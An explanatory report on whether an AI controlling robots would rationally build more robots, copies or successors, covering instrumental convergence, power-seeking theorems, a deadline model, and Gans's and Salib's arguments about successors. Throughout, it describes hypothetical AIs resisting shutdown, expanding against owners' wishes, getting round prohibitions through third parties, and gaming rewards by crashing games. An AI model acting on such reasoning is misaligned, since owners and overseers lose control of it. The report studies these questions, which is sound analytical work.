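# Whether an AI that controls robots would build more robots and AI systems

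## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI system that controls robots can put them to work on its task, or it can first have them build more robots, along with the factories, chips and power plants that more robots and AI systems require. Philosophers, economists and engineers have asked when it is better to build more first, how fast the number of machines could grow, and what would stop that growth. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the answers, because an AI that can add to its machines can do far more, for good or harm, than one limited to the machines people have given it.

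Suppose an AI runs a thousand factory robots and has a task that would keep all of them busy for ten years. If the robots did nothing else, they could double their number in a year. An AI that starts on the task at once finishes in ten years. If it spends the first year building, two thousand robots need five more years, for a total of six. Two years of building reduce the total to four and a half years, and three years reduce it to four and a quarter. A fourth year of building would raise the total to more than four and a half years, even though sixteen thousand robots would need only seven and a half months for the task itself. In this simple case, another doubling saves time only if the existing robots would need more than twice as long to finish the task as the doubling takes, so the AI should build no robots for a task that a thousand can finish in eighteen months.

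The example leaves out most of what makes the question hard: materials, the price of factories, rivals, owners who object, and whether robots can build robots without people. Robots cannot yet do this. Photographs from a May tour of a Beijing factory, in Associated Press' *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026), show human workers assembling the robots' legs. Robots are also still less efficient than people. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a research institute on China, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech said in January 2026 that its latest humanoids were at most half as efficient.

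### Capacity, growth and goals

*Productive capacity* is how much an AI and the machines it directs can make or do in a given time. *Expansion* means using present capacity to build more capacity instead of directly for the goal. The *doubling time* is how long a stock of robots, machines or output takes to double.

If robots can build everything that robot production needs, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, provided resources do not run short (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Growth is then exponential. A stock that starts at N and doubles every T years reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. The table starts from a thousand robots and compares doubling times of one year and six years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from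 Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

| Doublings | Robots | Years, if each doubling takes 1 year | Years, if each doubling takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 10 | 60 |

Ten doublings multiply the stock about a thousandfold, and half of the final million robots appear in the last doubling, so the growth looks unimpressive for most of its course. How long it takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which is why so much of the later argument concerns that number. Davidson and colleagues make the same calculation for the computing power behind AI, counting gains in software as well as hardware. It has lately grown about tenfold a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes three years. If it doubled every day, the same increase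 would take ten days. They offer a doubling every day as a conceivable limit, not a forecast.

An *instrumental goal* is something that an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. The extra robots in the example are an instrumental goal because the AI has no use for them except to finish sooner. An agent can have such a goal without feeling an urge to pursue it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, though many people do it to avoid trouble. He and others argue that more resources would help with almost any final goal, so very different AIs would seek them. This claim is known as instrumental convergence.

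*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its maker wants, whether the maker is a person or another AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, distinguishes two ways alignment can fail. In outer misalignment, the maker specifies a goal that differs from what the maker wants. Salib cites designers who penalised AI video game players for getting killed, hoping they would learn to play well. Some of the AIs learned to crash the game when they were about to lose. In inner misalignment, as Salib uses the term, the stated goal may be harmless, but the system develops harmful subgoals while pursuing it. For example, a cleaning robot that finds no vacuum cleaner in the house might steal one.

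### Three kinds of expansion

An AI might add robots and factories, copies of itself, or successors more capable than itself. These differ in cost, speed and the risk the AI takes on, but writers on the subject often do not distinguish between them.

Robots and factories are slow and expensive to build. Forethought put the cost of a humanoid robot in 2025 at roughly $30,000 to $150,000, so a million of them at $100,000 each would cost $100 billion. A new factory takes one to two years to build. Forethought expects that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid, production would take years to reach the millions. Self-replication would more plausibly involve a whole set of factories and machines that together make everything in the set than a single robot that copies itself. Forethought tentatively estimates that such a set would take on the order of a year to double for the first time,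 given present physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct it. Building more machines poses comparatively little risk to the AI's own aims as long as they are tools under its direct control, because a tool such as a welding arm has no plans that could diverge from those of the system that steers it. The AI does risk attracting attention, since mines and factories are hard to hide.

A copy is another running instance of the same AI system, and it costs very little to make where chips are available. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily create exact duplicates of themselves, and a developer that has trained a powerful system can immediately run very many instances in parallel, up to the limit set by its chips. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an autumn 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much human work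 OpenAI's GPT-5 could do. The model produced something like 19 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. At the speed of human thought, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, so this output would equal that of some 80 million people. But on software tasks with known human completion times, GPT-5 needed far more tokens than that to do a person's day of work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the AI could already do.

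The number of AI agents that the available hardware could run at once is rising. In a report of 2 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. This is not directly comparable with the older estimate, which covers a single company and counts human-equivalent workers, while Li's counts agents regardless of how much work each does.

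Whether a copy is safe for the AI that makes it depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is for something to happen, no matter who brings it about, an exact copy is an ally from the start. Even then, Steve Omohundro, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), expects each instance to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If the goal counts only what the AI itself produces, the copy is a competitor for the same resources. Salib makes this point about an AI that gives its own goal to a stronger system. If the AI's goal counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the stronger system's goal will count only the paper clips that system makes, so the two become rivals. The same reasoning applies to exact copies, except that neither is more capable than the other.

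A successor is a new or altered AI system, usually more capable than its maker. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a large stock of newly designed chips takes many months and building new chip factories takes years. So successors can arrive sooner than large numbers of robots, though much later than copies. Developing them also uses a great deal of computing power that could otherwise run copies. Epoch AI estimated that only about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, and the rest went to training and experiments.

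The risk to the maker is greatest when an AI builds a system more capable than itself. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware the first one runs on, and when the first tries to switch it off, the new system destroys it. In *Successor alignment*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), elifland and niplav define the successor alignment problem as the task of building a more capable AI that stays aligned to the AI that built it.

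In practice, making more AI systems leads to building more robots. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, describes the sequence in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*. A population of AIs could at first grow by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it ran out of efficiency gains, it would need robots to mine quartz, make wafers, run lithography machines, and build buildings and power stations. Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she wrote that AIs clearly lacked the capabilities for this.

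The kinds still need separate treatment because an argument about one may not apply to the others. For example, an AI that refuses to build a smarter successor because it might lose control of it has no similar reason to refuse to build ten thousand more welding robots.

### Who decides to expand

In the opening example, the AI may build more robots because its owner wants more output and tells it to expand, or it may do so for goals of its own, against the owner's wishes.

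Owners are already making such decisions, with people doing most of the work. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). It plans to have the first ones put parts in order at its Savannah plant, and wants them to assemble vehicle components by 2030. An owner like Hyundai expands only while the extra output is profitable. The Associated Press reports that in China, finding enough buyers for humanoids is harder than building them. Governments have motives beyond profit, and Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap robot labour would make possible.

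An AI with its own goal could have a reason to expand even if there were no buyers for what it produced. Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot whose only aim is to win chess games. His later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduces the reasoning to conditionals, such as that if copies of the system would mean more chess, it should try to make copies. The reasoning includes no condition about what the owner can sell or would permit. The owner's consent matters only insofar as it makes expansion easier or harder.

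Both cases matter to arguments about catastrophe. Expansion against the owner's wishes is the more direct danger, since it would put growing physical power behind a goal that no person chose. But expansion on the owner's orders can make this easier later. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, and companies may build that infrastructure for ordinary commercial reasons. Cotra notes, however, that AIs that killed every human before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. How far owners automate mines, power stations and chip factories therefore affects what a misaligned AI could later do without destroying itself.

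An owner's orders can also be dangerous when the AI obeys them perfectly. If growth were fast, a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger of concentrated power depends on the kind of expansion. Rapid progress in software alone could leave one country, or even one company, far ahead, while growth that needs chip factories, mines and power stations would spread influence among the many firms and states that own them.

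### What "rationally" means

In this report, an agent acts rationally when its action serves its goals, given its beliefs. Bostrom calls this instrumental rationality and describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly around it, and anyone predicting his behaviour would do well to assume that he will. Similarly, an AI could be rational in this sense even if it built a million robots for a pointless or monstrous purpose.

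The reference to beliefs matters too. Suppose the AI with the ten-year task believes its robots can double in one year, when they actually need six. Building first is rational given that belief, but doubling them once and then doing the task would take eleven years, one more than starting the task immediately.

None of this requires an AI to have wishes or fears as people do. Salib says readers can treat all such words as metaphors, so long as the system acts as if they applied. It also doesn't follow that present systems weigh their options in this way. A proof that expansion would serve some goal is not evidence that any existing AI has that goal, or that an AI with the goal would recognize that expansion serves it.

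The evidence on the whole question therefore comes from several kinds of work. Decision theory and game theory derive the best act from assumed goals and beliefs, so they can show when expansion, or a refusal to build successors, would be rational, but not whether a real AI meets the conditions. Strategic analysis covers the people and rival systems that might notice the expansion and respond, and the human labour on which an AI may still depend. On speed, economic calculations derive doubling times from prices and output, while engineering studies examine whether a set of machines could make all its own parts. Production records show the pace that firms and governments have reached, though always with human workers. Only experiments with AI systems provide direct observations of their behaviour, and those experiments use today's models in test settings that are very different from controlling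 a thousand robots.

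## Decision theory on when more robots serve an AI's goal

In the example of the thousand robots, building more robots first was the better choice because the task was long and the robots could double their number quickly. Instrumental convergence is a much broader claim, since it covers almost any goal. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, people can expect an advanced AI to expand even if they don't know its goal. Critics object that resources can be useful without being worth the time and risk of getting them.

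### The argument that almost any goal calls for more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Its argument for a drive to acquire resources depends on several premises, and a critic can reject any of them.

The argument begins with an AI that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. Omohundro expects advanced AIs to become more like this over time. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. An AI that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them acts as if it were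 maximising expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting the scores by probability, and picking the action with the highest total. Bostrom thinks the pressure towards consistency is weaker than this suggests, because an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

Resources must also be useful for almost any goal. Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Bostrom argues that an AI with mature technology could turn these into nearly anything it needed, including computers to run it faster, backup systems and defences. Omohundro expects an AI to prefer getting resources early, so it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Copies may also help an AI by doing more of the work, and losing one matters less if the AI spreads them over many places.

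Another premise is that nothing in the AI's goal counts against the means of achieving it. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to rob banks because money buys chess books and tutors, and its goal gives weight only to chess. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, so an AI clever enough to rob a bank would not necessarily see that chess is not worth the crime.

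Finally, the extra resources must be worth more to the AI than what it uses to acquire them. Bostrom's main case is an AI that has no rivals and can build self-replicating space probes. It would need to launch only one successful probe, whose descendants could gradually collect the resources of much of the observable universe. Since expansion would take so little, even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to expand. It could use the extra resources to plan better and to protect the planet. But Bostrom accepts that expansion may often not be worthwhile for an AI that can't easily acquire and use resources, and that rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. An AI with a thousand factory robots is much closer to these exceptions than to the main case.

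### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced part of this informal argument with mathematics. They used a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The action it picks in each state sets the probabilities of where it goes next. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward, and an optimal policy chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

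Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted. Subtracting R(s), the reward for s itself, leaves only the reward collected afterward. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards.

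The main results depend on symmetry. In a simple example, an agent can go left to one room or right to either of two others, and can stay for ever in the room it chooses. If a reward function makes the left room best, swapping that room's reward with that of a room on the right makes going right best. So every reward function that favours left has a counterpart that favours right, but some that favour right have no counterpart that favours left. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the rooms, and going right is best in four. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements like these when they prove that "most" reward functions favour an action.

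The same reasoning applies to shutdown if it is modelled as a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future and can reach many other lasting states, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a player who dies can reach only the "game over" screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

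Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents accumulate resources. Their proofs therefore don't show that an agent would build more robots, even though a million robots can bring about more outcomes than a thousand. Their results for average reward also leave out the main drawback of expansion, the rewards an agent misses while it builds. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future would lose nothing by spending ten years building robots, because rewards missed along the way don't affect that average. For an agent with a deadline, those ten years could be the whole period in which its work counts. Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

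The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex settings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality. It extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting in the agent can redirect it from one outcome to another. This includes any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. How far they optimise that reward is an empirical question.

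The theorems' use of "most" also gives every rearrangement of rewards equal weight, although developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems therefore give more reason to expect power-seeking when nothing is known about an AI's goal than when something is known.

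### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that Bostrom's argument conflates two claims: that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow does not try to become one because the wealth is not worth the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

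Some people have replied to Gallow that getting resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the AI's desires, because a drawback is something the AI does not want. This is true of some drawbacks, but others depend on facts about the world. For example, if doubling its robots takes a year, an AI that needs the output within six months is worse off doubling them, whatever else it wants.

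To find out how often pursuit would be rational, Gallow imagines an AI called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, her desire for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it, and her desire for one outcome reveals nothing about her desire for another. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such as building more robots and starting the task, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

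When Sia has more than two options, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result has the value of that one outcome, which she may like or dislike strongly. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over them, so it is usually moderate, and a moderate option is seldom the best of several. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also finds that in decisions with several stages, Sia is biased towards keeping her existing desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. But these biases do not make it more likely than not that she will seek resources or improve herself. Two of them could even conflict when she considers building more robots, since more robots may give her more choices later but a risky building programme leaves more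 to chance.

The result for one-off choices is weak evidence about robots, because the reason to build a robot is to use it afterwards. The result for decisions made in stages is more relevant, and there Gallow finds some support for Bostrom. Gallow replies that having more choices is different from having more power or resources in the ordinary sense. That is a fair reply to a general claim, but someone who knows that an AI wants to produce as much as possible does not need the general claim. More robots plainly help with that goal, so the remaining question is whether they are worth the delay of building them.

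Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random, but notes that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. This limits how strongly Gallow's results count against expansion. Developers' choices similarly limit how strongly Turner and colleagues' results count in favour of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has also criticised the power-seeking theorems.

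### Carlsmith's framework

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had earlier argued that advanced AIs were likely to seek power, has since worked out in more detail when doing so would be rational. His main case is an attempt to take over the world, but he says the framework also covers milder behaviour such as gathering resources. His conditions include that the AI can make plans and carry them out consistently, and that it considers plans that involve gaining power. It must also care, at least partly, about the results of its actions over a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI with five minutes to fetch coffee has no use for a takeover that would take longer.

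If an AI meets these conditions, the choice depends on what it expects to gain from power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and what it thinks of the means. It must compare all this with the best it could do without seeking power. A simplified version of the comparison uses S for the value the AI places on success after allowing for any dislike of the means, F for the value of failure, B for the value of the best alternative, and p for the probability of success. The attempt is rational if

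p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI and failure is worth 0. If cooperating is worth 90, gambling is better only when the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperating is worth only 10, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. An AI that can already get most of what it wants by cooperating therefore has much less reason to gamble.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Success would then be almost certain, so even a slight preference for more power would be reason enough to try. Forbidding the AI to lie or kill might not help, because it could choose a route that avoided whatever it counted as lying or killing. For a weaker AI with a few risky routes, it matters much more how good the alternative to takeover is and how bad failure would be, and even a rough prohibition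 could rule out a large share of its options. Similarly, building more robots is easier to justify when it is quick and safe than when it takes years and the AI could lose everything in the process.

### A worked example with a deadline

The figures in this example are this report's own arithmetic, based on assumed numbers. An AI wants to produce as much as possible before a deadline T months away. Its robots double every 12 months while they build more robots, and during that time they produce nothing for the goal. Their growth rate, r, is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. If the AI expands for s months and uses all its robots for the goal after that, then

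output = e^(rs) × (T − s)

in units of what the original robots produce in a month.

One more month of building adds about 5.8 per cent to the number of robots but uses up a month of production. The extra robots make up for the lost month only if they have at least 1/r = 12/ln 2, or about 17.3, months to work. So the AI should stop expanding 17.3 months before the deadline, and if the deadline is closer than that, it should not expand at all. This is an example of Omohundro's resource balance principle, under which a rational system divides its resources so that adding a little more to any use would do equal good. The rule also applies to the thousand robots with a ten-year task, which should build until the remaining work would take 17.3 months.

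With a deadline of 60 months, the best plan produces about 3.4 times as much as starting work at once, and with a deadline of 120 months, it produces about 54 times as much. The advantage grows quickly because each extra year allows another doubling, while the time spent on production stays the same.

Now suppose that in each month of expansion there is a risk h that someone stops the AI for good, before it has produced anything. Owners or rivals might do so, and so might a more capable successor of the kind that Salib thinks an AI would distrust. The chance of getting through s months is e^(−hs), so the expected output becomes

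e^((r − h)s) × (T − s)

With this risk included, the AI should stop expanding 1/(r − h) months before the deadline. If h is 3 per cent, that is about 36 months. If h is above about 5.8 per cent, the risk grows faster than the benefit, and expansion is never worthwhile, however distant the deadline.

| Months to deadline | Best months of expansion, no risk | Output relative to immediate work | Best months of expansion, 3% monthly risk | Expected output relative to immediate work | Chance of surviving the expansion |
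|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 24 | 7 | 1.06 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 36 | 19 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 60 | 43 | 3.4 | 24 | 1.2 | 49% |
| 120 | 103 | 54 | 84 | 3.1 | 8% |

The averages in the table don't show how large the gambles are. With a deadline of 120 months and a 3 per cent risk, the AI has an 8 per cent chance of producing about 38 times as much as it would by starting at once, and a 92 per cent chance of producing nothing. An AI that cares only about expected output should still take this gamble. An AI that also wanted to avoid producing nothing would expand for a shorter time or not at all.

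Only the extra risk from expansion counts in full against expanding. If the AI faced the same 3 per cent risk while working on its goal, starting work would not reduce the risk, and it should keep expanding until about 24 months before the deadline instead of 36.

The results depend even more on the doubling time. If the robots took six years to double, as the world's stock recently did, expansion would produce more than immediate work only if the deadline were more than about 104 months away. With 120 months available and no risk, the best plan would produce about 1 per cent more, instead of 54 times as much. A monthly risk of just under 1 per cent would be enough to make expansion irrational at any deadline.

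The model may overstate the value of expansion because it assumes the robots can keep doubling for as long as the AI chooses, although materials, energy or sites could run short. It may also understate that value by assuming that robots that are building more robots do nothing for the goal. A real AI might use some of them for the task and sell part of the output to pay for more robots. The model also leaves out rivals who might take resources that the AI does not claim early, which would be another reason to expand.

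### Which goals favour expansion

The AI in the example wants as much output as possible. This open-ended goal makes the strongest case for expansion because the AI can always use another robot. An AI with a satiable goal, which it can achieve completely, has less reason to expand. Suppose the deadline is 60 months away and the AI needs only what its existing robots can make in that time. It should start work at once, since expansion would add a risk of failure and no benefit. If it needed twice as much, it would have to expand for about 18 months. With a 3 per cent monthly risk of failure, it would have about a 58 per cent chance of surviving that period. Once it had enough robots to meet its target on time, it would have no reason to build more.

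Bostrom doubts that satiable goals are as safe as this suggests. He imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if expanding had no downside and the AI had no better use for the resources, it would continue. Similarly, the AI in the robot example could build spares if it was unsure whether its machines would break down. But the benefit of each additional check soon becomes tiny, so a satiable goal can lead to unlimited expansion only when expanding has almost no downside.

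Patience favours building more robots, as a distant deadline does. Suppose an AI has no deadline but values output less the later it comes. It should build more robots first if their number doubles faster than the value it places on output halves. If the robots double in a year, an AI that values next year's output at 40 per cent of this year's should start work now, while one that values it at 90 per cent should build. If doubling takes six years, an AI that discounts output by more than about 11 per cent a year should start work immediately.

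In the simple model, a patient AI with no deadline would go on building forever and never produce anything, because whenever it planned to start work, waiting another month would be better. In reality, growth would slow as resources ran short, and at some point it would be better to stop building. But Bostrom points out that discounting alone does not end expansion. An AI that discounts the future gives less weight to the resources it would gain in a hundred million years, but it gives equally less weight to the effort of gathering them at that time. The decision depends on how long the AI must wait between the effort and the benefit.

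A goal can also forbid certain means. An AI that may not take anyone's property could still buy materials and build robots, so the prohibition would slow it down or raise its costs without removing the reason to expand. An AI that may not acquire any robots beyond those its owner provides lacks that option, as long as the prohibition also covers substitutes for robots. Omohundro doubts that narrow prohibitions would work. He suggests that an AI that found changing its own code repellent might build other agents to run the improved code for it. Similarly, an AI that refused to build robots might persuade a company to build them and then rent them from it. These workarounds would still take time and could fail. In the deadline example, a ban that lengthened the doubling time from one year to six would make expansion irrational for most goals with a deadline of under nine years.

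Some goals give no reason to expand under any of these conditions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* mentions a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and considers them irrelevant to most real systems. But the goal of finishing an assigned job soon is common and not perverse, and it often gives no reason to expand either.

### AIs trained to finish bounded tasks

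Developers want AIs that can do things like plan a birthday party, work on a coding project for a week or run a company. Training an AI to do these jobs well would tend to produce some of the traits Carlsmith's framework requires, such as the ability to plan and a concern with results. Carlsmith finds the argument weaker for a long time horizon. If developers train an AI to make money over the next year, it may come to care about results over that year, but nothing in the training obviously makes it care about what happens afterward.

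In the worked example, an AI with a year to make money should not spend any of it doubling its robots, because the deadline is less than 17.3 months away. A week-long coding project or a birthday party is far too short for doubling to help. Even an extremely capable AI that tried to do each such task well, and had no further goal once it was finished, would have no reason to start building factories unless it could build them much faster than the example assumes.

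A bounded task that gives an AI no reason to build robots may still give it a reason to copy itself, because copying software can be much faster than building robots. Whether the AI is adding robots or software copies, expansion helps only when the deadline is more than about 1.44 times the doubling time. If an AI with access to enough chips could double its number of copies in an hour, copying itself could help with any task that would otherwise take more than about an hour and a half, provided the copies could share the work.

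The owner can also assign a longer task, such as running a manufacturing company for ten years. That is long enough for several doublings, and the owner may want the company to expand. An AI trained on many short tasks could learn to complete as many tasks as possible, rather than to care about each one separately. That open-ended goal would favour more robots and copies. The AI might also learn no stable goal. Gallow points out that most technology has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense, and asks why intelligent technology should be different.

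## Game theory and the reluctance to create successors

In the deadline example, each month of expansion carried a risk that someone would stop the AI permanently. One of the AI's own creations could do this, because a system stronger than its maker could take over the maker's robots and use them for something else. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that an AI that understood this danger would refuse to create such a system, and Salib reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If they are right, an AI might limit its own growth even if no person tried to stop it. How much growth this would prevent depends on what the AI would otherwise build.

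### Gans's contest for resources

Gans posted a first version of the paper in November 2017 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. The argument starts from Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. Economists know a milder form of this danger as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a shareholder, gives work to an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ. Contracts reduce the conflict but do not remove it, and with a superintelligent agent even a small remaining conflict could be disastrous. Gans therefore accepts that people cannot control an AI stronger than themselves, and asks what happens if AIs cannot either.

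The 2018 paper models the struggle for resources as a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Nobody trades. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns without losing anything, and weaker agents cannot join forces. Gans ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI, which owns nothing at first. If the AI is stronger than every person, and more resources always let it make more paper clips, it takes everything.

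An AI would not start out that strong, so Gans next makes strength something the AI has to buy. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and people at strength s own f(s). After taking everything from the people weaker than itself, the AI has this much left for paper clips:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI should keep buying strength as long as the next-strongest person owns more than the extra strength needed to rob them costs. In an example made up for this report, strength runs from 0 to 1, and people own 10 units of resources, spread evenly across that range. If reaching strength y costs 4y², the AI should reach strength 1, where it takes 10 units, spends 4 and has 6 left. If it costs 10y², the AI should stop at strength 0.5, after taking 5 units and spending 2.5. The AI must also be able to pay for each step with what it has already taken from weaker people.

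So far, the AI becomes stronger simply by spending resources. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Gans justifies this by the division of labour, since a specialist would learn its job faster and better than a paper-clip AI that tried to do everything. One specialist might research how to turn wood into metal for paper clips, while another might attack buildings and strip them for metal.

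The paper-clip AI can safely switch on the researcher, which gains no power and so cannot rob it. Switching on the power-seeker would be dangerous because its goal is to gain as much power as possible. It would spend every resource on this, become stronger than its maker, and take what its maker owned. The paper-clip AI would then make no paper clips. It therefore leaves the power-seeker switched off, and the researcher, reasoning in the same way, does not create one either. Gans concludes that these AIs would acquire resources only through voluntary trade, which would leave people no worse off. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a post on the blog Digitopoly, Gans adds that an off switch might not help, because the power-seeker could treat the switch, and whoever held it, as a threat.

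Salib objects that the model relies on two strong assumptions, that AIs can improve themselves only through such specialists and that they cannot align those specialists. Gans discusses both. The danger to people would return if a single AI could learn to gain power while committing itself to its original goal, and Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this. Gans also considers a power-seeker whose goal is to collect resources, hand them over and stop. It could never be quite sure that its maker would not need it again, so it would avoid switching itself off and might keep gathering power with resources its maker wanted for paper clips. This case resembles Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paper clips, and both depend on further action having almost no downside.

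The assumption about specialists matters most for an AI that already controls robots. An AI with a thousand factory robots might become more powerful by building ten thousand more and controlling them itself. It would not need a separate power-seeking AI, so Gans's reason for restraint would not apply. The earlier version of the model, in which the AI acquires as much strength as is worth the resources required, would fit this case better.

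The model's peaceful outcome also depends on how people behave. In the jungle economy, anyone could take whatever an AI with no strength owned. The paper-clip AI has something to protect only if people respect its property and leave it running. If it expected its owners to switch it off next month, it would have much less to lose by creating a power-seeker.

### Why a shared objective may not be enough

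In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, first posted in 2023, Salib does not assume that AIs must use specialists. The argument starts with the usual reasons for people to fear a stronger AI: its goals may differ from theirs, it has reason to seek resources and protect itself whatever its goals are, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. These reasons also apply when the maker is an AI.

An AI seems to have one advantage over people in making a successor. People struggle to specify what they want, but an AI's objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, is code that it could give to a successor. But in the example of the rival paper-clip makers, copying the function created a competitor, because each system counted only its own paper clips. Salib therefore considers having the maker and successor share a single function that runs on the same hardware and gives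 both the same score. Alternatively, the maker could retrain itself and become the successor.

Salib argues that even this would not guarantee shared goals, because an AI's goals may differ from the function used to train it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an AI learns to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

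An AI that earned its rewards by bending metal into paper clips might come to care about bending metal. A successor trained with the same reward function might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient, and come to care about casting. The successor would score better, but its maker would see it as using up metal for the wrong purpose. To prevent this, the maker would have to find its own learned goal among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and build that goal into the successor. People cannot yet do this for the AIs they make, and Salib expects it to be about as hard for an AI. The AI would face the same problem if it retrained itself, because the retrained system would have no reason to want its old goal back.

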